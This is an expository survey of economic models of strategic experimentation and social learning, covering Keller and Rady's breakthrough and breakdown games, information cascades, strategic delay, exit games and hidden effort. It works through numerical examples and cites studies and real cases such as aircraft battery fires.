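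In one example, a good risky option succeeds on average 1.5 times per unit of time and a bad one 0.5 times. Each success pays 2, the safe option pays 1.5 per unit of time, and the discount rate is 1. A lone agent stops experimenting when the probability it assigns to the risky option being good falls to about 0.162. Two agents who cooperate stop at about 0.128.

Suppose a pioneer is considering one more trial at a belief of 0.16, just after a lone agent would have stopped. A success would triple the odds and raise the belief to 0.36. That is above the myopic cut-off of 0.25, so the neighbour would come back, which meets the first condition for encouragement. The second condition is also met, because at 0.36 the option is still more likely to be bad than good, so the pioneer would have much to learn from the neighbour's results.

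Keller and Rady prove that in every Markov equilibrium of their game, including the unequal ones, at least one agent keeps trying below the lone agent's cut-off. They start by supposing that everyone stops at that cut-off. An agent there would give up as much by trying as a lone agent would, so it would be content to stop only if a success were worth no more to it than to a lone agent. But a success would raise the belief enough for all the agents to try, and the agent would then see the others' results as well as its own. A success would therefore be worth more to it than to a lone agent, so it would keep trying.

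This strengthens the case for taking turns. In Example A, the last agent to work always did worse, at some beliefs, than it would have if all agents had behaved alike. Here, if the agents swap roles often enough, though still a finite number of times, all of them do better than if they had behaved alike, including the last to work. Taking turns also makes shirking less tempting. When all agents behave alike, one that shirks keeps the group more hopeful, and the others respond by working harder. When they take turns, shirking freezes the belief and delays the next agent's turn.

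The anticipation effect, in which a working agent's payoff rises as its turn to rest gets closer, also appears in the most lopsided equilibrium that Keller and Rady compute. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the impossible schedule of infinite swapping, where it first appeared. It is small, and hard to see even on their graph.

Researchers could not find a single best way to share the work. Promising the last agent a better payoff after a success makes it persist a little longer, which helps when the group is pessimistic. But it also makes the other agent stop sooner when the group is hopeful, and this second effect is about five times as large as the first.

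### Checking whether news is conclusive

The most direct check uses past options whose quality is now known. An analyst can measure how often the good ones produced a success and how often the bad ones did before they were identified as bad. The first rate divided by the second is the factor by which one success should multiply the odds that an option is good.

Bad options may sometimes succeed even if none has been seen to. If they went through 30 agent-years of trials without a success, their true success rate could still be as high as one per ten agent-years, at 95% confidence. That is the rate for a good option in Example A, so the record would not rule out that a success is no evidence that an option is good. Ruling out a rate a tenth as high would take about 300 agent-years without a success.

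Agents' behaviour also indicates whether they consider a success conclusive. After a conclusive success, everyone adopts the option and nobody leaves. If companies return to a site after a strike and leave again after a few dry wells, they did not regard the strike as conclusive. An inconclusive strike should also draw fewer companies back after years of dry wells than it would early on. A success that triples the odds raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.75, but from 0.16 only to 0.36, whereas conclusive news raises it to 1 from any starting point. Behaviour reflects only what the companies believe, which may be wrong, so the count of past successes is the better guide where there is one.

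Treating doubtful news as conclusive causes the largest errors just after a success. In Keller and Rady's example, an analyst who made this mistake after a success that began from a belief of 0.16 would declare the option good when there was still a nearly two-in-three chance that it was bad. The drug that might raise a cure rate from 60% to 70% is a more extreme case. One recovery moves the belief from 0.50 to only 0.54, and if the drug does work, it takes about 140 patients on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it works.

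Wrongly assuming that news is conclusive matters less for predicting when a group will give up. An analyst who made this mistake would expect self-interested groups of two and of eight to make the same number of failed trials. The larger group would in fact persist somewhat longer, which the analyst might mistake for cooperation. In the noisy example the difference is slight, since four self-interested agents are almost as likely as two to abandon a good option. If persistence rises steeply with group size, that is still good evidence that members are doing more than pursuing their own interest given their current beliefs.

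## When the news is a failure

Some options reveal their quality only by failing. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) uses the example of aircraft batteries. Manufacturers wanted to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lithium-ion ones, which are lighter for the energy they store. A good lithium-ion battery works without incident, but a bad one may catch fire. After batteries burned on two of Boeing's 787s in January 2013, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

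Each agent has a safe machine with a known running cost $s$ and a risky machine that costs nothing to run until it breaks down. A bad risky machine breaks down at random at rate $L$, and each breakdown costs $h$ on average. In the simpler version, covered first, a good risky machine never breaks down. The rest is as in Example A, except that agents now want to keep their costs low, and $q = 1-p$, the chance that the risky machine is bad, is easier to track than $p$.

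Example B sets $s = 1$, $h = 2$, $L = 1$ and $r = 1$, again with a decade as the unit of time. A bad machine costs 2 per decade on average, the safe one costs 1 and a good one costs nothing. As in Example A, a good option is better than the safe one by 1 and a bad option is worse by 1.

### Quiet years build confidence

A breakdown proves that the machine is bad and sends everyone back to the safe one permanently. Until then, each quiet day is mild good news. If $K$ agents are using the risky machine and nothing breaks,

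$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -K L\,q(1-q).$$

This is the equation for $p$ in Example A, except that now the chance of a bad option shrinks. If a lone agent starts at $q = 2/3$, the odds are 2:1 that the machine is bad. They fall to even after about seven years without a failure and to 1:2 after about fourteen.

Agents who learn from successes use the machine heavily at first, then less as time passes without a success. When agents learn from breakdowns instead, they start cautiously, if at all, and use the machine more the longer it runs without a breakdown, until they are all using it or it breaks down. Once they have started, they never abandon a good machine, and they eventually find out if the machine is bad.

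### The worst odds a group should accept

Since agents who start should carry on until something breaks, the cost of the whole plan can be worked out at once. If the machine is good, it costs nothing. If it is bad, the first breakdown among $N$ agents arrives at rate $NL$, and discounting reduces a cost that begins at that moment to a fraction $NL/(r+NL)$ of its size. One agent then pays $h$, which comes to $rh/N$ per agent as a steady flow, and every agent pays $s$ from then on. The expected cost per agent is

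$$q\,\frac{NL}{r+NL}\left(\frac{rh}{N}+s\right),$$

and the group should start if this is less than $s$. The joint cut-off is therefore

$$q^*_N = \frac{(r+NL)\,s}{(rh+Ns)\,L}.$$

In Example B this is $(1+N)/(2+N)$, or $2/3$ for a lone agent, $3/4$ for two and $5/6$ for four. Thirty agents acting as one should try a machine that has a 97% chance of being bad. If it is bad, they will find out from a single breakdown, which takes about four months on average.

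These cut-offs correspond to a $1/(N+2)$ chance that the option is good, the same as in Example A. The match does not depend on the numbers chosen, because the two formulas are identical when written in terms of how much a good option gains and a bad one loses relative to the safe option. But in Example A the cut-off is where a group should stop, while in Example B it is the lowest chance at which a group should start.

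Experimenting is also worth more when agents learn from breakdowns. At even odds, a lone agent in Example B expects a cost of 0.75, which is 0.25 less than playing safe. The lone agent in Example A gained only 0.125. In both examples, a bad option leaves the agent 0.5 worse off than the safe one would, but the agent in Example A also has an even chance of giving up on a good option.

### A corner in the cost curve

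In Example A, it was enough to consider one last trial. That doesn't work here, because a trial is worth making only if the agent means to continue if the machine doesn't break. Suppose a lone agent at $q = 0.6$ ran the risky machine for a day and then went back to the safe one. It would incur an extra cost that day and gain nothing, because it would switch back whether or not the risky machine had broken. Yet the agent should start the risky machine, since running it until it breaks has an expected cost of 0.9.

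This produces an unusual kink, which Keller and Rady treat as one of their main results. On a graph of a lone agent's expected cost against $q$, the line rises with a slope of 1.5 until it reaches the safe cost at $q = 2/3$, where it abruptly becomes flat. In the earlier games, the payoff curve met the safe payoff smoothly, and economists often find a cut-off by assuming that it will.

The explanation lies in the learning benefit of a trial, which is now

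$$b(q,u) = \frac{L\,q(1-q)\,u'(q) - L\,q\,[\,s-u(q)\,]}{r},$$

where $u(q)$ is the agent's expected cost. The first term is the gradual improvement while nothing breaks, and the second is the setback when something does. At the cut-off the agent already expects to pay $s$, so a breakdown can't change its future costs and the second term is zero. The gradual improvement has to cover the whole extra cost of the trial, which is $1/3$ per decade at $q = 2/3$. It can do that only if the expected cost starts to fall at a definite slope as soon as the belief improves. In Example A the chance of a success could pay for the last trial by itself, so no such slope was necessary.

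### What two agents do on their own

An agent whose neighbour is using the risky machine fully will join in only if its expected cost is below $s - c(q)$, where $c(q) = Lhq - s$ is the extra cost of using the risky machine today. In Example B this threshold is $2 - 2q$. If both agents use the machine until it breaks, each expects a cost of $4q/3$, which is below the threshold as long as $q$ is no higher than $3/5$. For $N$ agents this limit on $q$ is $(1+N)/(2N+1)$, which falls towards $1/2$ as the group grows.

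Within this limit, agents in every Markov equilibrium act exactly as a united group would. Once $q$ is low enough for everyone to join, it can only fall further until a breakdown ends the experiment, so nobody has a reason to slack off later. Two self-interested agents who start at even odds therefore gain as much as they would by uniting, whereas in Example A they got about a third of the extra gain.

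At worse odds the agents hold back. If they behave alike, each must be indifferent between the two machines, and the expected cost is

$$W(q) = 2-(1-q)\left[3+\ln\frac{2q}{3(1-q)}\right].$$

Each agent then commits the share $k(q) = [1-W(q)]/(2q-1)$ of its resources to the risky machine. This share is 42% at $q = 0.65$, 29% at $2/3$ and 8% at 0.70, and reaches zero at about 0.716. Starting from 0.70, two agents need almost eight years without a failure to become hopeful enough to commit all their resources to it. If they cooperated, they would need a little over two.

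The stopping point of 0.716 lies between the lone agent's cut-off of 0.667 and the joint cut-off of 0.75, so both familiar effects are present. The encouragement effect is easiest to see if South follows the lone agent's rule and North responds optimally. North would start alone at $q = 0.721$, because a quiet spell would lead South to start too. After about two and a half quiet years, at $q = 2/3$, South would start and North would rest until $q = 3/5$, when it would rejoin. Unlike a success in Example A, a quiet spell leads the neighbour to start while there is still plenty to learn.

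Hörner and Skrzypacz point out another benefit of this pattern. When agents can see each other's effort, an agent who slacks also hurts itself, because the others become less optimistic than they would have been and so do less.

The table sets the two kinds of news side by side for two agents who behave alike.

| | Example A: successes | Example B: breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a quiet spell | Agents cut back | Agents do more |
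| Lowest chance of a good option at which a united pair tries | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest at which a lone agent tries | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lowest at which two self-interested agents try | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Lowest at which they try at full effort | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Usual mistake | Giving up a good option | Never starting one |

Larger groups are bolder, but not nearly bold enough.

| Agents | Worst $q$ at which a united group starts | Worst $q$ at which self-interested agents start | Cost per agent at $q = 0.70$: united | Same: self-interested |
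|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.716 | 0.933 | 0.967 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.738 | 0.840 | 0.913 |
| 30 | 0.969 | 0.756 | 0.723 | 0.856 |

Agents who behave alike never start trying a machine when $q$ is above $0.76$, however many of them there are. A united group of four should try a machine that has an 80% chance of being bad, but no number of self-interested agents would. An outsider could easily miss this loss because an untried machine leaves no record of failures.

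It is unclear whether threats could close the gap. Agents can sometimes reach the joint optimum by punishing shirkers, but Hörner and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the breakdowns model, so this result may not hold there.

### The free ride that is worth nothing

Two agents who take turns can start at slightly worse odds, up to $q = 0.737$. In the most unequal arrangement, North uses the machine alone for the first two quiet years, until $q$ falls to 0.699. South then uses it alone for a little over four years, until $q$ falls to $3/5$, and from then on both use it.

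North does better than South, even though South rests while the odds are worst. At $q = 0.72$, North's expected cost is 0.958 and South's is 1, the same as if nobody ever tried the machine. If North's machine breaks, South stays with the safe one and its cost is 1. Otherwise South has to take over at the point where working is no better than playing safe, so its expected cost is still 1. North's early work lets it rest later, when South's trials are worth more to it. The agents could share the burden more evenly by swapping roles more often.

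In Example A, taking turns did better on average than behaving alike wherever the two differed. In Example B, which does better depends on the odds. At $q = 0.70$, taking turns lowers the average cost from 0.967 to 0.953, because one agent working fully does far more than two agents who each commit 8%. At $q = 0.65$, it raises the average cost from 0.875 to 0.881, because two agents behaving alike already do almost as much as one working fully, and they speed up sooner as the odds improve.

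### When free information does harm

Suppose two agents who behave alike start at $q = 0.66$, and each expects a cost of 0.892. A laboratory then offers them a free test whose result will move $q$ to either 0.62 or 0.70, with equal probability. Their expected costs would be 0.828 after the good result and 0.967 after the bad one. The average, 0.898, is higher than 0.892, so they would be better off without the test.

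The harm comes from how the agents respond to each other. In this range an agent is indifferent about its own trials, so all its savings come from its neighbour's trials. A full trial by the neighbour is worth more at 0.70 than at 0.62, but the neighbour commits only 8% of its resources at 0.70, compared with 72% at 0.62. The test therefore shifts the neighbour's effort to where it is worth less. An agent can't avoid this by ignoring the result, because its neighbour will still act on it.

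Only weak information does this damage. A conclusive test would cut the expected cost from 0.892 to 0.66, and the agents' own trials also help on average, since a breakdown is conclusive. The harm also depends on the agents using the machine less than fully before the news arrives. At even odds, both already use it fully, and a small shift in belief would not change what they do.

Whoever controls the results of past trials can influence the group by choosing when to release them. In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) find that the best policy in their model of technology adoption is to report bad news at once and delay good news.

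### Failures that leave doubt

When good machines can break down too, a single failure does not prove that a machine is bad. As with inconclusive successes, each failure multiplies the odds that the machine is good by the ratio of a good machine's breakdown rate to a bad one's.

Suppose good machines in Example B fail once a century on average. Bad ones fail once a decade, so a breakdown multiplies the odds that the machine is bad by ten. An agent who thought there was a 5% chance that the machine was bad would raise this to about 34% after one failure and carry on. A second failure soon afterwards would raise it to 84%, and the agent would stop. A lone agent's cut-off is now about 60%, lower than before because even a good machine has some cost.

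Keller and Rady show that the main results still hold. A united group follows a single cut-off. Self-interested agents who behave alike start at worse odds than a lone agent, but at better odds than a united group. The cost curve also keeps its corner. A weak free signal can still do harm if good machines fail rarely enough.

The aircraft batteries fit this version better than the conclusive one. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in nine days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such events in that many hours would have been less than 1 in 70,000.

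That was nearly conclusive evidence against the estimate, but much weaker evidence against lithium-ion batteries in general. In a press release about its switch to nickel–cadmium, Airbus (2013) said it was confident in its own lithium-ion design and would continue test flights with it. It switched because nobody had yet explained the 787 incidents and it wanted certainty for the A350 programme. Boeing kept lithium-ion and put the battery in a steel enclosure vented to the outside. FlightGlobal later reported that Airbus had delivered its first A350 with lithium-ion batteries, and that the aircraft entered service in January 2016.

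So the retreat lasted about three years, while a conclusive breakdown would have ended the use of these batteries permanently. The case also strains two other assumptions. Boeing's response was to change the risky option, whose quality is fixed in the model. And Airbus used four smaller batteries where Boeing used two larger ones, so a failure of one company's design was only partial evidence about the other's. (The model also makes the agent who has a breakdown pay its whole cost, though a fire on an aircraft can obviously hurt other people.)

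### Choices that cannot be undone

*Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) models a large population of consumers who choose when, if ever, to adopt a new product. Adoption is permanent, as it is for a patient who has eye surgery but not for a company that can take a battery out again. A good product is worth 1, a bad one $-1$, and not adopting 0. Consumers get chances to adopt at random times, and new adopters' experiences produce public news.

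Suppose the news comes as breakdowns and $n$ is the rate at which consumers adopt. If the product is bad, each new adopter adds $\lambda$ to the rate of breakdowns. A consumer who waits for a moment avoids a loss of 1 if there is a breakdown in that time, which happens at rate $(1-p)\lambda n$. The price of waiting is the delay to an expected payoff of $2p-1$, which costs $r(2p-1)$. When there is no outside source of news, consumers are indifferent if

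$$n = \frac{r(2p-1)}{\lambda(1-p)}.$$

As time passes without news of a failure, $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the rate of adoption rises sixfold. More hopeful consumers lose more by delaying, so they will wait only if there are more new adopters to learn from. Eventually so few people are left that they would learn too little by waiting, and they all adopt at the first chance. Total adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt. The curve has this shape only if the population is large enough, patient, and not too optimistic at the start.

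When news comes as breakthroughs, consumers who are willing to adopt don't wait for one, because it would only confirm their decision. Everyone adopts at the first opportunity until $p$ falls to a cut-off, and then adoption stops unless a breakthrough arrives. The adoption curve is therefore steepest at the start.

In Example B, each agent was willing to start at worse odds when there were more agents. Frick and Ishii find no such encouragement effect, because each consumer is too small to influence what the others will do. Without outside news, their consumers won't adopt a product that is more likely to be bad than good.

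When news comes as failures and some consumers are already holding back, a larger population or better sharing of experiences brings no benefit. Consumers respond by waiting longer, which exactly cancels the gain from the extra information. Adoption is slower for good and bad products alike. An unusually impatient consumer can end up worse off, because learning slows at first and speeds up only later.

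Frick and Ishii cite, as loosely supporting evidence, a study of farmers in Mozambique. It found that farmers who knew many adopters of a new crop could be less likely to adopt it early themselves. The shape of an adoption curve is weaker evidence, because products can also spread in an S-shape when news of their existence travels gradually or when tastes differ. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) show in *Gradual learning from incremental actions* that even slow, partial adoption can occur without breakdowns, when feedback arrives gradually. To tell whether people are waiting for others to take the risk, an analyst would need to know what kind of news they expect and whether they adopt sooner when they have fewer people to learn from.

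## When agents see what others chose but not how it went

In the models so far, agents could see how their neighbours' trials turned out, but often they can see only what the neighbours chose. A passer-by can count the diners in a restaurant without knowing whether they are enjoying the food. The diners presumably had a reason for going in, but it may have been that other people were already there.

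Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two unfamiliar restaurants. All of them initially think restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that the first had a tip for A, which cancels their own tip for B, so they fall back on the 51% and also choose A. The second person would have chosen A whatever their tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision as the second. All 100 end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

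Everyone here reasons sensibly. The second person is no worse off for copying the first, but doing so hides their own information from everyone who chooses later. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. It resembles free-riding, except that these agents already have the information and fail to pass it on.

### How fast a cascade forms and how often it is wrong

An information cascade is a run of choices in which each agent copies its predecessors regardless of its own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculate how likely a cascade is. In their model, agents take turns in a fixed order, and each decides once whether to adopt a risky option. The option is equally likely to be good or bad, and an adopter gains as much if it is good as it loses if it is bad. Each agent has a private signal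 that is right with probability $a$, and tosses a coin if the two choices look equally attractive.

Suppose $a = 0.7$ and the option is good. The first agent follows its signal. The second does the same if its signal agrees with the first agent's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. There are three possible results:

- Both adopt, with probability $a^2 + a(1-a)/2 = 0.595$.
- Both refuse, with probability $(1-a)^2 + a(1-a)/2 = (1-a)(2-a)/2 = 0.195$.
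- They differ, with probability $a(1-a) = 0.21$.

If the first two agents both adopt, the third should too, even if its own signal is unfavourable. Two adoptions are about three times as likely when the option is good as when it is bad, while an unfavourable signal is only about 2.3 times as likely when the option is bad as when it is good. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's choice and also adopts, as does every agent after it. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two agents choose differently, their signals cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

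The chance that no cascade has begun is 21% after two agents, 4% after four and less than 1% after six. Let $w$ be the chance that the group ends up in the wrong cascade. It can get there through the first two agents, or they can differ and the next pair start again:

$$w = \frac{(1-a)(2-a)}{2} + a(1-a)\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{(1-a)(2-a)}{2(1-a+a^2)}.$$

With $a = 0.7$ this is $0.195/0.79$, or about 0.25, and by symmetry it is the same for a bad option. Even a million agents will end up wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with 30% for a single agent relying on its own signal.

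| Accuracy of each signal | One agent alone is wrong | A long line of agents ends up wrong | The majority of eleven signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

The last column is what agents could achieve by showing one another their signals.

Seeing results would also help, but mostly when the option is bad. Suppose everyone could see how each adoption turned out, and one result was enough to show whether the option was good. No group would then stay with a bad option, because the first adopter's result would reveal it. But groups would still reject a good option 19.5% of the time, whenever the first two agents both refused it, because nobody would then produce a result that could change the others' minds.

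Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case that fits this pattern, taken from a 1952 study of a New Mexico village. Hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that this may have been a wrong cascade that corrected itself. If so, the growers corrected it because they ate the corn, and they would not have learned how it tasted if they had all refused the seed at the start.

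### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on the evidence of the first few agents, however many join later. In the example, the odds in favour of an adopted option stay at about 3 to 1, so a little public news can end the cascade. Suppose a public report goes against the option, and such reports are right only 57% of the time, less often than a single agent's signal. The next agent with an unfavourable signal will still refuse the option, and agents will start using their own evidence again.

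Occasional public news also makes agents more likely to settle on the right choice. With signals that are 75% accurate, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the thousandth agent is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. One public signal per thousand agents, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. Once a cascade has begun, public news can only help, but a weak report released before anyone has chosen can leave some agents worse off because it makes the early choices less informative.

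A few agents who ignore the crowd can have the same effect, provided that the others know who they are. If Banerjee's second diner had been known to always follow their own tip, the third would have realised that the tip was for B, and everyone from then on would have gone to B. Banerjee also suggests keeping the first few agents from seeing one another's choices. In the 70% example, if the first eleven choose this way and everyone afterwards can see their choices, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 25% to about 7%. The eleven lose little, since without this rule even the last agent in a long line would be right only 75% of the time.

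Agents learn least from each other when the best-informed one goes first. If the first agent's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, every later agent defers to the first. The whole group then relies on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time. A better-informed agent is more useful later in the order, because its evidence may be strong enough to outweigh the earlier choices.

Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, show that a group can settle permanently on the wrong choice only if there is a limit to how strong any one agent's signal can be. In the 70% example that limit is 7 to 3. If there is no limit, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to choose differently from the rest, and later agents will know that only strong evidence could have led to that choice. All the agents may still end up choosing alike, but their agreement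 is then evidence that the choice is right, because an agent with strong enough evidence against it would have chosen differently.

Cascades also depend on choices being coarse. An investor who can put in any amount shows how confident it is by how much it invests, and Banerjee points out that no information has to be lost if choices can vary as finely as the evidence behind them. He adds that they often can't, because machines come in only a few sizes.

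### Waiting for someone else to go first

These agents must choose when their turn comes, but in Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994), agents can wait to see what others do.

For example, two companies might be considering similar investments, each of which will gain 1 if conditions are good and lose 1 if they are bad. Each company has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. A company with favourable evidence is 60% confident that conditions are good, so investing now is worth 0.2 to it. A company with unfavourable evidence stays out. Waiting a year reduces the investment's value by a tenth.

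If one company were sure to invest at once on favourable evidence, the other would do better to wait. After a year it would know what the first had found, and could invest only if the news was good. Waiting would then be worth 0.27. But if both wait, neither learns anything and the year is wasted. In equilibrium, a company with favourable evidence invests at once with probability 74%, which makes investing and waiting equally attractive to the other.

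Each agent expects a payoff of only 0.2, the same as if it had no neighbour, although both could have expected 0.3 by sharing their evidence at the start. When both have favourable evidence, there is about a one-in-fifteen chance that both hesitate. Each then takes the other's hesitation as bad news, its confidence falls to 48%, and neither ever invests.

This would not happen if waiting cost at least a third of the investment's value, because both companies would then act on favourable evidence immediately. Similarly, in Chamley and Gale's general model, investment is not at risk of collapsing when agents have to wait long enough between decisions. When the waits are very short, the game ends quickly, and sometimes in a collapse. Beyond a certain size, a larger group generates no more information, because the extra agents simply wait. In the limit, as the group grows, a period of low investment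 is followed by either a surge or a collapse. Zhang (1997) also finds a delay followed by a sudden rush to invest when some agents have better information than others.

### Waiting for someone else to leave

Agents may also have to decide when to give up. In *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2004), every agent starts on the risky option, sees its own results, and sees who else has left. Leaving is final, so no agent can stop, let the others experiment, and then return.

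An agent whose neighbour is still trying the risky option will persist through worse results than it would accept alone, because the neighbour may have had good ones. With two agents, the longer the neighbour stays, the worse the results the agent will tolerate. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that, despite this mutual reassurance, everyone eventually leaves a bad option, while there is some chance that nobody ever leaves a good one.

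In a large group the delay is short. Some agents have such bad results in the first round that they leave immediately, and the rest can tell from how many leave whether the option is good. Agents expect to learn this, so they will stay for one more round even if they think the option is very unlikely to be good. If the option pays 1 or $-1$ a round and agents discount by 10% a round, a 1-in-11 chance that it is good is enough. Only agents who leave a good option in the first round make a lasting mistake.

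That depends on some agents getting very bad news at once. In Murto and Välimäki (2010), *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, bad news builds up slowly, and the delay can be long. One version of their model is Example A with private successes and permanent exit. As before, a lone agent that starts from even odds and has no success gives up after seven years, and nobody in the group leaves before then either. For most of the time after that, nobody leaves. An agent without a success grows more pessimistic as time passes, but seeing that nobody else is leaving makes it more optimistic, and the two effects cancel.

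Eventually someone leaves, which shows that they had no success, and everyone else without a success then wants to leave too. But if they all left at once, the number remaining would reveal the truth, so each would do better to stay a moment longer and see it. Each therefore leaves with some probability, and each departure makes the others more likely to follow. The wave of exits ends when a moment passes with no departures, or when everyone without a success has gone.

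For a very large group, their formulas show that just after the seven-year mark, waves start at a rate of one every five years if the option is bad, and half of them end in collapse. If the option is good, waves start at a rate of one every ten years, and almost none end in collapse. Agents with a bad option therefore stay ten years longer, on average, than they would alone. But hardly anyone abandons a good option, whereas a lone agent does so half the time.

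Compared with acting alone, seeing others' choices raises the value of a good option from 1.75 to 2 and lowers that of a bad one from 0.5 to 0.25, so the average stays at 1.125. If the same agents had shared their results, they would have learned the truth almost immediately and had an expected value of nearly 1.5.

Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille (2010), in *On Games of Strategic Experimentation*, explain why agents gain so little from watching each other's choices. An agent about to leave would benefit from news that changed its mind, but the only news it can get from watching a neighbour's choices is that the neighbour has left, which would make it more inclined to leave too. If it could see a neighbour succeed, it would have a reason to stay.

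These results all assume that leaving is final. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that agents would sometimes want to return, and in 2016 they described the general problem, where agents see each other's choices but not the results, as largely unsolved.

### Telling a crowd that has learned from one that has copied

An experimenter who hands out the private signals can see who is ignoring theirs, but other observers have to infer it. Agreement is a poor guide, and so is learning that many people went along despite private doubts, because they would do that in a well-informed crowd too. It is more useful to find out how many people chose before seeing what others chose. If eleven people choose independently, each with a 70% chance of being right, and split nine to two, the evidence favors the majority's choice by nearly 400 to 1. If a million people instead copy the first two, the evidence favors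 their choice by only 3 to 1.

An analyst can compare separate crowds to judge whether they have learned or merely copied. Crowds that have learned the truth about the same option will agree, but two isolated crowds that have merely copied will settle on opposite choices 37% of the time when private signals are right 70% of the time. The comparison works only if the option suits both crowds equally well. Differences in taste can also mislead within a single crowd. Smith and Sørensen (2000) show that people with different preferences may keep making different choices forever without anyone learning more from them, so varied choices don't prove that a crowd is still learning.

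If weak news makes most people switch their choice, their earlier agreement was probably based on little evidence.

When agents are deciding whether to leave, when a quiet period occurs matters more than how long it lasts. In the large-group version of Example A, an observer learns nothing from the first seven years without a departure, because nobody would have left in that time whether the option was good or bad. After that, a bad option could cause a collapse at any moment, so continued quiet is evidence that the option is good. Ten more years without a collapse raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 73%, and twenty raise it to 88%.

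## When agents can hide effort or results

An agent may not see how hard its neighbours are trying, as with co-authors, or how their trials turned out, as with shoppers. In a third case, agents can announce their results, truthfully or not, and each must decide whether to believe the other, as with two laboratories working on the same problem.

In some cases, hiding effort or results reduces free-riding, and it can even lead a group to experiment too much.

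### Effort that a partner cannot see

Suppose the two agents in Example A see each other's successes but not each other's effort, and North secretly takes a year off. At the start of the year, each believes the option is good with probability 0.4. South assumes both agents are trying, so after a year without a success it lowers its belief to 0.353. North knows that only South was trying, so it lowers its belief only to 0.376. If South had seen North take the year off, its belief would also be 0.376.

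Whether North gains by resting depends on whether South can watch. If South can watch, it stays more hopeful than if North had worked without success, so it works harder later, which benefits North. If South can't watch, it does nothing to make up for the lost work. North is then the more hopeful of the two and has good reason to do the work itself.

Hiding effort therefore removes the slowdown in Example A. There is an equilibrium in which both agents work at full effort until their belief falls to $1/3$. From a starting belief of $1/2$, this takes three and a half years, whereas two agents who behave alike and can watch each other approach this belief but never reach it. Each agent's payoff rises from 1.147 to 1.177, close to the 1.192 of a united pair. But the two agents still miss a good option half the time, as a lone agent would.

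*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) analyses a joint project that a single success completes. Success pays every partner the same, whoever achieves it, but each partner bears the cost of its own effort. Waiting is more tempting here because a partner who waits may never have to do the work.

In a simple version, a success is worth $v$ to each partner, a year of full effort costs $\alpha$, and a good project succeeds on average once per year of full effort. Consider a partner who might put off a little work for a moment. Per unit of work, the expected net gain is $vp-\alpha$, so the delay costs $r(vp-\alpha)$. But the other partner, working at a share $k$ of full effort, may complete the project in the meantime. This happens at rate $kp$ and saves the first partner $\alpha$. The two effects balance when

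$$k(p)=r\left(\frac{v}{\alpha}-\frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Suppose a success is worth ten times the cost of a year's full effort, and the discount rate is 10% a year. The table compares this equilibrium with the one in which the partners behave alike but can see each other's effort.

| Belief that the project is good | Each partner's effort if hidden | Each partner's effort if visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 29% |
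| 0.30 | 67% | 11% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.15 | 33% | 1% |

The partners take about a year to go from a belief of 0.5 to 0.2 when effort is hidden, and nearly seven years when it is visible. In both cases their effort shrinks as the belief approaches 0.1, where a lone agent would stop, but never reaches zero. If they acted as one, they would work at full effort until the belief fell to 0.05.

Adding partners makes the project slower. Each partner is willing to work only if the others' combined effort is no more than $k(p)$, so each does less as the group grows. At even odds, two partners together do 1.6 times as much as one person working full time. Five partners together do only as much as that one person, and larger groups do less. Bonatti and Hörner find that deadlines help with this procrastination, while better monitoring may not.

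### Hidden effort when quiet is reassuring

In Example B, where news comes as breakdowns, a secret year off has the opposite effect. Suppose again that both agents initially believe there is a 40% chance that the option is good. If North secretly rests and the year is quiet, South thinks both agents were testing the option and raises its belief to 44.9%. If it had seen North rest, it would have raised its belief only to 42.4%.

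If South can see North slacking, it becomes less hopeful and does less, which is the penalty described earlier. If South can't see it, South carries on as planned, and North learns from South's trials without that penalty. Visible effort speeds up experimentation when agents are waiting for a breakdown and slows it when they are hoping for a breakthrough. Hörner and Skrzypacz attribute this reversal to the way observed effort changes beliefs.

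Resting also changes North's own view. In Example A it left North more hopeful than South and so readier to go back to work, but in Example B it leaves North less hopeful and so inclined to rest for longer. An agent who does a little more than planned finds the lack of a breakdown more reassuring and wants to do even more.

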